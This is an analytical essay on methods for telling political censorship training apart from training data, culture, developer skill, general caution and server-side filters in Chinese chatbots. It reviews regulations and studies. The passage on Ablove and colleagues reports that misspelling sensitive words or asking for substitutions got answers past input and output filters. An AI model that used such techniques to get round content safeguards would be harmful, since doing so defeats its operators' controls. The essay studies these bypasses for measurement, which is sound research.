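# How researchers separate censorship training from training data, culture and general caution in Chinese language models

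## How political limits can enter a Chinese language model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chinese companies build some of the most widely used ones, including DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qianwen (Qwen outside China) and Baidu's Ernie Bot. On subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or the status of Taiwan, these models refuse to answer, change the subject or repeat the Chinese government's position more often than American models do. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured this difference with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They suspect government regulation is the cause but warn that their comparison cannot prove it.

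Political limits in a Chinese model may have causes other than censorship training. Censors had removed a great deal from the Chinese web before any developer collected it, and state media supply part of what is left. Cultural norms may shape what Chinese users and companies want from a model. Developers also differ in skill and funding. Ordinary safety training, which companies everywhere use, can make a model refuse anything that looks risky. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how a company builds a model and at which stages someone can add limits.

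### From text predictor to assistant

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. The developer feeds the model a very large collection of text, called the corpus, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that store what it has learned) so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. After enough training, it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The saved result, called the base checkpoint, continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Given the line "Who was Liu Xiaobo?", it may produce an encyclopedia entry or four more quiz questions, since both follow such lines on the web.

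Post-training turns the base checkpoint into an assistant. Developers first train it on requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning). They then collect people's preferences between competing answers and reward the model for producing the kind people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The result is the chat checkpoint, the version people use in an app. It treats the same line as a request and either writes a short biography or apologizes instead of answering.

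Lin (2026) warns in *Six misconceptions about large language models* against picturing post-training as a filter on top of an unchanged model, because instruction tuning and RLHF alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. If a developer trains a model to avoid a subject, those weights hold both the avoidance and the facts, so nobody can recover the facts simply by removing a filter.

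A refusal openly declines to answer. ChatGLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, responded to some of Pan and Xu's questions with an apology and a statement that an AI assistant can only provide objective information. Deflection is harder to spot because it looks like an answer. When Pan and Xu asked one Chinese model about internet censorship, it wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites.

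Some developers also release models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. This matters to researchers because the downloaded copy keeps any limits in the weights but not the filters on the company's servers. In *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, a 2024 piece for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Yu put the same questions to Chinese models on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and on Chinese platforms. In response to the statement that governments should not punish people for mocking national leaders, Qianwen on Hugging Face defended such mockery as free speech. On ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site, Qianwen's answer depended on the type of regime.

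Yu overstates the result by calling the Hugging Face versions uncensored, because DeepSeek's model kept to the party line in both places. The test was also small, with seven statements and four open-ended questions, and Qianwen and Baichuan sometimes reversed their answers when Yu repeated a prompt.

### One question on its way through

The Chinese government imprisoned Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate who called for political reform and an end to single-party rule. When Pan and Xu asked about him, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. Several things could have caused this error.

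The limit may come from the web text used to train the model. Censors delete posts and block pages, so Chinese text collected years later contains little about people like Liu. Pan and Xu note that information about protests and other collective action is largely missing from Chinese digital text for this reason. This limit doesn't require any action by an AI developer, and it affects foreign companies' models too. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite studies in which Western models give censored answers when the prompt is in Simplified Chinese.

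The developer then chooses a corpus from text on the web. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and building a dataset of keywords. A keyword list that included Liu's name would presumably remove hostile, friendly and neutral pages alike. The state also offers material, such as the "mainstream values corpus" from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Ball and Hackemann rate filtering before pretraining as the most expensive limit and the deepest, since a model cannot produce information that its corpus lacked unless later training or the prompt supplies it.

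Developers can also add political limits in post-training, at lower cost. In that case the corpus may well have contained Liu's biography, but the chat checkpoint has learned not to give it. According to 2024 press reports cited by Ball and Hackemann, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of the prompts to be declined concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. The effects of this training persist in the weights, but further fine-tuning or adversarial prompting can get around them.

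The last place limits can enter is the serving filter, software that the company runs around the finished model. Yu describes a simple form, a keyword list. When a sensitive word appears in the user's question or the model's output, the user has to restart the conversation. The filter may therefore block a good paragraph that the model wrote about Liu. Such a filter is easy to change and does not alter the model's weights, and researchers use this in later tests.

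A keyword filter is unlikely to explain why a model described Liu as a Japanese scientist, because filters block text and do not invent biographies. A corpus with almost nothing on Liu would lead a model to guess, but post-training that steers it away from what it has read might do the same. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell which was the cause.

### What the 2023 rules require

Chinese rules cover each of these points that a company controls. The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with six other bodies and which took effect on 15 August 2023.

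Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the party-state's official list of public virtues, and to keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause bans terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Most of what follows from the law also groups political limits with ordinary safety rules.

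Article 7 covers the data used for both pretraining and the "optimization training" that follows. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources and must work to improve the data's truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Article 8 requires written rules and spot checks for data labellers. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Under Article 19, inspectors may ask where the training data came from and what rules the labellers followed.

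These requirements apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to that public. The text is therefore narrower than Pan and Xu's description of the Measures as requiring government approval of every Chinese-made model before release. A company that only published weights for users abroad could argue that it is exempt. The exemption may make little difference to the big developers, because they run public services in mainland China.

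### The standard that fills in the numbers

The Measures do not define phrases like "effective measures". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard GB/T 45654, sets numerical requirements and has been in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and testing, so a company that ignores it presumably takes a risk when it files. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which are themselves under supervision, helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

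A company must sample each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and exclude the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". A source can be a whole web domain, so a foreign news site with enough forbidden articles would be excluded entirely, including its sports pages. The company then filters the remaining data with keyword lists, classifiers or manual checks. An assessor who follows the standard's appendix examines at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand and expects 96 percent to pass. The "illegal and unhealthy" category covers 29 kinds of risk. The first is inciting subversion of state power, and others include age discrimination and leaking trade secrets.

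The standard suggests safety fine-tuning the model on examples that human annotators have checked. At least 90 percent of sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks (the 29 plus two about accuracy and reliability). The standard defines this output as text straight from the model, before any other processing. Read literally, this means the restriction has to be in the model's weights, because a keyword filter added to an unrestricted model would not count. Anyone who downloads those weights gets the restriction too. The company must also screen users' input and suspend service to people who keep entering forbidden material.

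The appendix also describes two banks of at least 500 questions each. One holds questions that the model must refuse. The other holds questions that it must not refuse, on topics including China's system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model can fail by refusing too much. On these topics a company needs answers that contain none of the listed risks, and the safest answer is likely to be the official account. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard's 2024 forerunner, singled out that document's guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history. Anyone who measures censorship only by counting refusals will count answers that repeat the official account as uncensored.

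It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these rules. In its note to the English text, CSET says it is unclear whether the stricter parts can be enforced, given the competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release models. By the summer of 2026, no general AI law had replaced the Interim Measures. In July, the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所 reported in its bulletin *人工智能月刊* (2026) that the state planning commission wanted to speed up work on one.

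### Companies as enforcers

Pan and Xu see the AI rules as part of an older pattern, in which the government makes technology companies police their own platforms and the CAC oversees the companies, which it can fine or shut down. In 2024, 238 generative AI services completed the filing process. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported that the capital had over 200 registered models by January 2026, or 30 percent of the national total, which implies roughly 700 nationwide.

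Between filings, the CAC runs campaigns under the name "Clear and Bright". Its campaign against AI misuse ran from April to July 2025 and mainly targeted face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content. By June the authorities had dealt with over 3,500 products and removed 960,000 items, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Political content was a lesser concern. According to the CAC, as quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict web-crawling standards, while 360 and DeepInsight improved the recognition models that block politically sensitive and pornographic content.

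Pan and Xu take this as evidence that the regulator made companies modify their AI models to restrict politics. The wording supports a slightly different claim, that one company changed its corpus and two others changed what look like filters. The passage doesn't mention post-training, and the "questionable" sources could be subversive, pirated or just poor quality.

A four-month campaign that began on 30 April 2026 dealt more directly with the models. Its targets included registration, safety review and the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* also lists the management of open-source models. By July the authorities had taken down nine open-source datasets, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*.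 Alibaba had improved its keyword interception, and DeepSeek had built anomaly detection into its data collection. DeepSeek's change was a defence against people who plant text to manipulate a model, so it need not be political. In the second phase the regulator pressed the operators of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qianwen and Ernie Bot to check their services for content harmful to minors, according to the Guangzhou outlet 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026).

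### Where a limit sits and why it is there

A gap in a model's training data can itself result from censorship. Suppose a researcher finds that a Chinese base checkpoint, before any post-training, knows almost nothing about Liu Xiaobo. The gap comes from the corpus, but the developer may have caused it by dropping whole domains to stay under the 5 percent limit. Or censors may have deleted the pages years before China had any rules about AI, in which case the cause is still political, even though no AI company was involved.

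A refusal that appears only in the chat checkpoint came from post-training, but it may reflect general caution rather than political censorship. Post-training under China's content rules combines political limits with other safety limits, and annotators work from a single list that includes separatism, pornography and gender discrimination. A model trained on such a list may refuse a question about Xinjiang because its developer wanted to block that subject, or because the question contains the words "ethnic" and "violence". In the second case, it would probably refuse the same question about Belgium.

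## The rival explanations and what each predicts

Asking the same question about Belgium is a sensible test, but its result means little until the researcher knows what they want to measure and what else could produce the same refusals.

### The effect, and why outsiders can't measure it directly

Imagine two models that start from the same pretrained weights. One is the chat checkpoint that the developer released. The other, its twin, went through the same post-training without the political examples, meaning the requests, answers and preference judgements that teach a model to refuse, deflect or give the official line on restricted topics. The effect of censorship training is the difference between the two:

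effect = behaviour of the released model − behaviour of the twin

Suppose the released model refuses 50 of 100 questions about Chinese politics and the twin refuses 12. The effect is then 38 percentage points. The worked example below uses the same invented numbers.

Both models learned from the same corpus, so the definition misses the effects of Chinese censorship that come from censors or the developer removing text from it. If a gap in the corpus is why the released model gets Liu Xiaobo wrong, the twin will get him wrong too, and the difference between them will be zero.

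Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't have the twin model. The developer has little reason to train one and doesn't publish the post-training data that anyone else would need to do so. The same problem exists outside China. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that developers increasingly train and ship models through pipelines that users cannot observe. Researchers also can't remove the effect of the political examples from the finished weights. Even an engineer inside the company would have to decide which examples count as political, and removing a question like the one about Xinjiang would also remove some ordinary safety training.

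So researchers use stand-ins for a model that differs only in its censorship training. The base checkpoint has the right pretraining but lacks all of the post-training. An American chat model has had ordinary safety training, but a different company trained it on a different corpus. DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison. Its general chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, both come from one base checkpoint, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and gave them to V3, which censored 13.4 percent of them. Pretraining can't explain a difference between two models that share it, so post-training matters. The comparison is still imperfect, because the two models' post-training also differed in many ways unrelated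 to politics, and the prompts were chosen because R1 censored them, which guarantees that R1 looks worse.

### Six explanations

Several of the following can be true of one model at once.

Censorship training is post-training that teaches a model to refuse, deflect or give the official line on topics the state restricts. The term includes training by a company that guesses what the regulator wants, even if no official wrote the examples.

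The corpus effect is the part of a model's political behaviour that comes from what its pretraining text contains or lacks. Deleted posts, state media and the developer's own filtering all contribute. Some of the causes are not political. Pan and Xu mention that Chinese social norms and literary traditions shape humour, sarcasm and indirectness online. An American rater might well mistake an indirect answer for an evasive one.

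Cultural and market norms are what users, customers and annotators want from a model without any instruction from the state. Annotators who find a blunt answer about a national leader rude will mark it down, and the model will learn from that. Norms are hard to separate from censorship because decades of state control have affected what people find rude. A workable rule is to count a judgement as a norm if the annotator would have made it with no regulation in force.

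Developer skill covers money, chips and expertise. A weak model gets obscure people and events wrong in every field. This explanation matters most for studies that score accuracy. Pan and Xu treat a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship, but they acknowledge in a note that a model with sparse knowledge can also give one by making up facts.

General caution is a tendency, learned in ordinary safety tuning, to refuse sensitive-looking requests of every kind. Researchers can mistake it for censorship when they test a model on sensitive subjects. Naseh and colleagues examined a public collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that an American model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, also declined about 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting. For their own collection, they removed any prompt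 that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They call what remains "local censorship" and define it by the owner's policies or intentions, but their procedure only establishes that R1 withholds answers where the American models don't. Censored training data could also contribute to that difference.

The sixth explanation is the serving filter that the company runs around its model.

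### Four comparisons

Researchers mostly rely on four comparisons. They ask the same question in Chinese and in English, ask about China and about another country, ask political and non-political questions, or test a base checkpoint against the chat checkpoint trained from it. In the table, "worse" means the model gives a full and accurate answer less often, whether it refuses, deflects or gets the facts wrong. Within a column, explanations marked with the same letter predict the same result.

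| Explanation | Chinese or English prompts | China or another country | Political or non-political requests | Base or chat checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship training | Worse in Chinese, if most of the political examples were Chinese (A) | Worse for China (B) | Worse for political requests (D) | Chat only (F) |
| Corpus effect | Worse in Chinese (A) | Worse for China (B) | Worse for political requests (D) | Already in base (G) |
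| Cultural and market norms | Worse in Chinese (A) | Worse for China, if users dislike criticism of their own country (B) | Worse for political requests (D) and for other taboos | Mostly chat (F) |
| Developer skill | Worse in the model's weaker language | No difference (C) | No difference at equal difficulty (E) | Already in base (G) |
| General caution | No difference, if safety tuning covered both | No difference (C) | No difference at equal risk (E) | Chat only (F) |
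| Serving filter | Worse in Chinese, if the word lists are mostly Chinese (A) | Worse for China (B) | Worse for political requests (D) | In neither, if both run locally |

In every column of the table, censorship training predicts the same result as at least one rival explanation, so no single comparison can isolate it. Comparing requests that differ only in the country named can rule out general caution and developer skill. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that general caution gives little reason to expect a model to treat a request differently just because the country's name has changed. Comparing base and chat checkpoints can rule out the corpus effect and developer skill. If a gap is specific to China, appears only in the chat checkpoint and persists when the researcher runs the weights locally, the remaining explanations are censorship training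 and norms.

Cultural norms are the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Questions that would bother a censor but not ordinary users are probably the most helpful for this. It's hard to imagine a Chinese user taking offence at "Who is the leader of China?", so a model that refuses to answer it is unlikely to be reflecting its users' norms.

A generally cautious model should refuse more often as a request sounds more dangerous, while a model that has learned to avoid a topic should refuse even a mild factual question about it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that Chinese models refused to say what happened at Tiananmen Square however mild the wording, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as requests sounded more dangerous.

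The language comparison is the weakest of the four. Pan and Xu reason that if social context or state influence on the training data were behind the refusals, models should refuse more in Chinese than in English. They do, but this gap is much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models, so Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't explain the whole difference between those models. But a Chinese developer may have filtered its English text as well, since the rules on data sources apply to foreign sites, and then the training data would affect answers in English too. Censorship training would also produce a language gap if the company wrote its examples mostly in Chinese. The result even depends on whether researchers count refusals or state-aligned framing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Chinese prompts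 raised the rate of state-aligned framing in all nine models tested, Chinese and foreign, by 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points. Refusals did not show the same pattern, and several models refused more in English.

Pan and Xu's other check has a similar gap. They classed 30 of their 145 questions as less sensitive and argued that culture, market demand or weak technology should make the models differ on those questions too. The check works reasonably well against weak technology but does little to rule out the corpus effect, because censors delete mainly sensitive material. A model trained on censored text should therefore do worse on the sensitive questions and about as well as other models on the rest.

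### Difference-in-differences

Since nobody has the twin, researchers often approximate it by subtracting twice. A difference-in-differences is the gap between two conditions in one group minus the same gap in a comparison group. For requests about China and about another country, it looks like this:

difference-in-differences = (a − b) − (c − d)

Here a and b are the Chinese models' refusal rates on requests about China and on the same requests about the other country, and c and d are the comparison models' rates on those two sets.

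In an example with invented numbers, a Chinese model refuses 50 percent of a set of requests about China and 20 percent when the requests name France, a gap of 30 percentage points. A Western model refuses 12 percent and 10 percent, a gap of 2 points. The difference between the two gaps is 28 points. Subtracting each model's refusal rate for France removes the effect of general caution, because a model that avoids anything risky will do so for France as well. Subtracting the Western model's gap removes the effect of whatever makes any model more hesitant about the China prompts, for instance because the Chinese events in the set might be bloodier than the French ones.

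If the Western company, worried about diplomatic trouble, tightened its model on China alone, so that it refused 30 percent of the China requests and still 10 percent of the French ones, the calculation would become (50 − 20) − (30 − 10) = 10. The estimate would fall by almost two thirds even though the Chinese model hadn't changed. If the company instead tightened its model equally on both countries, to 30 and 28 percent, the estimate would still be 28. So the comparison models can be very strict without distorting the estimate, as long as their strictness doesn't depend on the country.

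Changing which models are in the comparison group can cause the same problem. When Liu and colleagues dropped two American models, one of their estimates fell from 18.4 points to −0.9.

Even with a well-chosen comparison model, the estimate is too small if censorship training also makes a model refuse more requests on other subjects. If the twin, which refuses 12 percent of the China requests, refuses 10 percent of the French ones, like the Western model, then censorship training raised refusals of the French requests from 10 percent to 20. The formula treated that increase as general caution and subtracted it, giving an effect of 28 points on the China requests instead of the true 50 − 12 = 38.

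If a model refuses 95 percent of requests about France, its refusal rate for requests about China can be at most 5 points higher, however much political training it has had.

The same arithmetic works for political and non-political requests, or for base and chat checkpoints. With checkpoints, the comparison group is a foreign model's base and chat pair, and subtracting its gap removes the usual effects of turning a text predictor into an assistant. In each case, the estimate is right only if the comparison group's gap equals the gap the twin would have had, which no one can check directly.

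### Filters on the company's servers

The serving filter is a different kind of rival explanation because it isn't part of the model. A researcher who uses a company's app or its API (the channel through which other software sends prompts to the company's servers) tests the model and the filter together. The filter's blocks are a source of measurement error in studies of what post-training did.

Counting a filter's refusals as the model's own can cause a large error. DeepSeek tested its models with and without what it calls a risk control system, on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. Turning the system on raised R1's rejection rate from 5.6 to 27.3 percent and V3's from 8.1 to 25.4 percent. Politics was not one of the categories, so a filter can make a model look generally cautious as well as politically censored.

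In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the NDSS 2026 security conference, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues observed the filter by comparing what the server sent with what the user saw. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, using software that sat between the browser and the server and decrypted the traffic. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions, put each into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and sent all 240 versions to every service five times in March 2025. When they asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a short paragraph naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a content security warning instead.

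Blocks occurred at three stages: on the question itself, around the web search, and while the answer was arriving. Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14, although all five companies have the same regulator. Every service blocked somewhat more questions in Chinese than in English, but some individual questions were blocked more in English. For example, Qwen's input filter stopped two questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but the service usually answered both in Chinese.

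Blocks on the question were very consistent across the five runs, but blocks on the answer varied because they depend on what the model happens to write. Of the 349 questions that had an answer blocked at least once, only 29 had one blocked in all five runs. A researcher who asks each question once would get a noisy result.

Ablove and colleagues also saw 57 short refusals that the models had written themselves, 36 of them an identical sentence from DeepSeek. Such refusals are hard to tell apart from a filter's messages by reading them. Doubao's filter, for example, returns a Chinese sentence meaning "Sorry, I can't answer your question". Pan and Xu detected refusals by searching short answers for words such as "sorry", which would count both filter messages and the models' own refusals. Liu and colleagues deliberately count platform blocks as refusals, and they acknowledge that their experiments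 can't separate the effects of the serving software from those of the weights.

Ablove and colleagues misspelled sensitive words, or asked the model to replace them in its answer, and got relevant answers to every question that an input or output filter had blocked. The models could therefore answer these questions, although a relevant answer may still follow the party line. Web search was on throughout, so the answers also depended on the pages each service fetched. The companies update these services often, so the March 2025 counts may no longer hold.

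Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 through DeepSeek's API at about the same time. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had deleted and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each as a social issue in China. For 12 topics (1.9 percent), the server returned no reasoning or answer, only the error "Content Exists Risk" for four and an empty reply for the other eight. On another 72 topics, R1 reasoned about the subject but gave a final answer that contained none of the topic's keywords.

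The error messages almost certainly came from a filter, because a model doesn't produce server error codes. The empty replies probably did too. The source of the 72 off-topic answers is much harder to identify, because they could come from censorship training or from software that steps in between the reasoning and the answer, and the two look the same through the API.

To rule out general moderation, Qiu and colleagues added a baseline of 20 topics, such as global warming, the 9/11 attacks and the death of Queen Elizabeth II. R1 answered all of them normally, but 20 topics are too few to rule it out. If the baseline topics had failed at the same 1.9 percent rate, a set of 20 would still show no failures about 69 percent of the time. For the off-topic answers, a clean baseline would occur by chance about one time in eleven, which is only suggestive. The baseline also differs from the main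 set in two ways, since its topics aren't about China and are mostly less contentious. Setting the deleted topics in another country would have made a better comparison.

### Running the weights locally

When a researcher runs open weights locally, the filter on the company's servers can't return "Content Exists Risk", so any remaining refusal comes from the weights. DeepSeek confirms in its paper that locally deployed models lack its risk control system, and it warns developers of this and advises them to add something comparable.

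Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship remains when the model is run locally. In most cases the model skipped its reasoning and produced a stock paragraph praising China's position. They call this the first time a locally run model has shown such behaviour. That seems doubtful, because Yu's 2024 test for ChinaTalk had already found a DeepSeek model on Hugging Face keeping to the party line.

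Running the weights locally has practical limits. V3 has 671 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer to hold, so many researchers rent access from a hosting company. Naseh and colleagues ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure. This avoids DeepSeek's filter, but a host can add its own. The downloaded version may also differ from the one in the app, which DeepSeek can update at any time. Running the weights locally also rules out only one of the six explanations, so researchers still have to separate the other five.

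It doesn't work for models whose weights the company hasn't released. Lin regards the boundary between the model's own behaviour and outside filtering as opaque in those models. Inspecting the traffic, as Ablove and colleagues did, is one of the few options left, and it works only when the server's messages reveal the filter.

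## Comparing Chinese models with Western ones

Most outside researchers put the same questions to released Chinese and foreign chat models and tally the responses. This is cheap and doesn't require access to the models' weights. But Liu and colleagues warn that comparing developers can't isolate the effect of regulation, because Chinese and American companies also differ in their training data, budgets and annotators. Their own estimate also varied a lot with the choice of models. Pan and Xu recognized that companies differ in these ways and tried to address it with three checks on the rival explanations.

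### The questions and the scoring

Pan and Xu wrote their 145 questions in Chinese in June 2023 and translated them into English. Every question has the same form, "Please tell me about" followed by a person, event, organization or law. Of the subjects, 74 come from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Another 57 come from Human Rights Watch's reports on China for 2015 to 2022, and 14 are events that censors removed from social media. The subjects range from Tank Man, who faced down a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989, to a 2013 village protest in Xiamen. Because the state had already suppressed most of these subjects, the refusal rates measure how models handle known taboos, not politics in general.

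Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot in 2023, and DeepSeek in 2025. They also tested five American models: Llama2, Llama2-uncensored (a variant that refuses less often), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, and GPT-4o in 2025. Each model answered every question in 100 separate conversations, except Ernie Bot, which completed fewer, and the question order was shuffled each time. Pan and Xu queried the models through APIs, so they would have attributed a block by a serving filter to the model itself.

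They scored the answers in three ways. To detect refusals, they searched answers under 100 characters for certain phrases, and the results agreed with human and machine ratings over 90 percent of the time. The phrases include "I do not know" and "I do not have", so a short, honest admission of ignorance would count as a refusal. They also measured length in characters. Finally, they called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key components of the correct one. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. This score agreed with human judgement 83 percent of the time.

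### What the models answered in Chinese

The table gives the results for the Chinese prompts, calculated from the regression in Pan and Xu's supplement. Where they tried several temperatures (a setting for how random the answers are), it shows the results at the lowest temperature.

| Model | Year tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60.2% | 8.3% | 172 |
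| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36.5% | 22.6% | 265 |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 31.7% | 17.7% | 180 |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 9.9% | 8.6% | 422 |
| Llama2-uncensored | 2023 | 2.8% | not scored | 319 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.4% | 10.0% | 377 |
| Llama2 | 2023 | 1.3% | not scored | 315 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 0% | 6.2% | 513 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0% | 8.0% | 965 |

ChatGLM refused least often of the Chinese models, but still more than three times as often as any American one. BaiChuan refused most on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and hardly at all on Chinese leaders or historical events. The ranking of topics was similar for the other Chinese models.

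The inaccuracy scores are less clear. The supplement's text describes the Chinese models as significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, but its own table supports this only for Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. BaiChuan's score of 8.3 percent is also misleadingly low. The regression keeps all 145 questions for every model, so the percentages are presumably shares of all responses, including refusals. BaiChuan answered only about 40 percent of the time, and roughly a fifth of those answers were completely wrong. The equivalent share is over a third for DeepSeek and about a tenth for GPT-4. When it answered, ChatGLM was about as accurate as GPT-4.

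Answer length adds little to the comparison. After removing refusals, Pan and Xu still find that Chinese models write less on average, but much of that difference comes from GPT-4o's very long answers. DeepSeek's remaining answers were 386 to 425 characters long, compared with 382 to 390 for GPT-4's.

Some of the wrong answers are hard to attribute to ignorance because the questions themselves contained the relevant facts. Pan and Xu asked about "the pro-democracy activist Wei Jingsheng", and a Chinese model replied that no official information in China showed him to be one. It added that everyone should obey the law and safeguard national security. The question about Liu Xiaobo, which drew the answer that he was a Japanese nuclear scientist, had already called him a Nobel Peace Prize winner.

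### Asking the same questions in English

Pan and Xu take the small gap between Chinese and English prompts as evidence that training text can't account for the whole difference between Chinese and foreign models. Their argument needs the premise that what a model learns from Chinese text affects only its answers in Chinese. One set of weights answers in both languages, so this is doubtful. Suppose Chinese text adds c percentage points to a model's refusals in Chinese, and a share t of that effect carries over into English. Then:

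language gap = c × (1 − t)

If some text in a model's training data raises its refusal rate by 30 points in Chinese, and 80% of that effect carries over to English, the English rate rises by 24 points and the language gap is only 6. A foreign model trained without that text would have a refusal rate 30 points lower in Chinese. The text alone would therefore produce a small language gap and a large gap between developers, which is the pattern Pan and Xu found. They didn't measure how much of the effect carries over.

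The evidence that the language gap is small is also limited. Ernie Bot received no English prompts, and ChatGLM refused too rarely for its language gap to be large, so the evidence comes mainly from BaiChuan and DeepSeek. The Chinese and English versions of a question also sometimes differ in more than language. Pan and Xu's Chinese prompts use "June Fourth incident" and "three years of difficulty", which are milder than the English "massacre" and "Great Chinese Famine". The harsher English wording could increase refusals in English and make the language gap look smaller. At least one question has more sensitive wording in Chinese, using "Republic of China", a name Beijing rejects for today's Taiwan, where the English version uses "Taiwan".

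Western products can also have large gaps between languages. According to figures cited in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Google's chatbot Bard refused 90 percent of queries about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. Google probably restricted the Russian version more tightly, though a filter or less training in Russian could have contributed. The size of a language gap may therefore depend mostly on which languages a company chose to restrict. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon (2026) takes the related view that geopolitical bias starts in post-training and that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

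Non-Chinese models aren't a clean baseline for comparison. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it evaluated.

A better reason to doubt that training text caused the refusals is that a gap in the corpus should make a model guess or repeat the official account, not apologize. Web pages don't normally end with "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information." Llama2's results support this. Its Chinese was so weak that it sometimes answered in English, yet it refused only 1.3 percent of the time. I would therefore accept Pan and Xu's conclusion for refusals, but mostly for this reason and not because of the language check. The argument doesn't extend to the models' inaccurate answers, which a thin corpus could easily produce.

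### Thirty less-sensitive questions

The gap between Chinese and foreign models is much smaller on the 30 less-sensitive questions, and Pan and Xu count this as evidence against explanations based on training text, market demand or weak technology. These questions cover topics such as Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong, the domestic violence law, Taiwan and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Pan and Xu picked them by their own judgement, leaving out dissidents and repressive events, then searched for each on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to make sure that information about it was available.

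The Baidu search undermines the first premise where training data is concerned. Developers get much of their text from the Chinese web, so by choosing topics that Baidu covers, Pan and Xu selected the 30 questions partly for being well represented in Chinese training text. An effect of the training data would therefore hardly show on these questions. Testing for it would require politically harmless subjects that are scarce on the Chinese web, such as minor foreign politicians, and sensitive subjects that state media cover at length.

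The question sets also differ in how well known their subjects are. Almost any model's training data includes a great deal about Mao, while questions about the 2013 village protest would be hard for any model. A weak model would do worse on the obscure questions for reasons unrelated to politics. This affects comparisons of accuracy more than comparisons of refusals, since the weak American models rarely refused.

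DeepSeek is the best evidence against the skill explanation. It was the most capable of the four Chinese models, and its answers to the 30 questions averaged around 600 characters, longer than those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it could clearly write about China. Yet on the full set of questions it refused over a third of the time and had the highest inaccuracy rate of any model, the opposite of what we would expect if the cause were a shortage of money or expertise.

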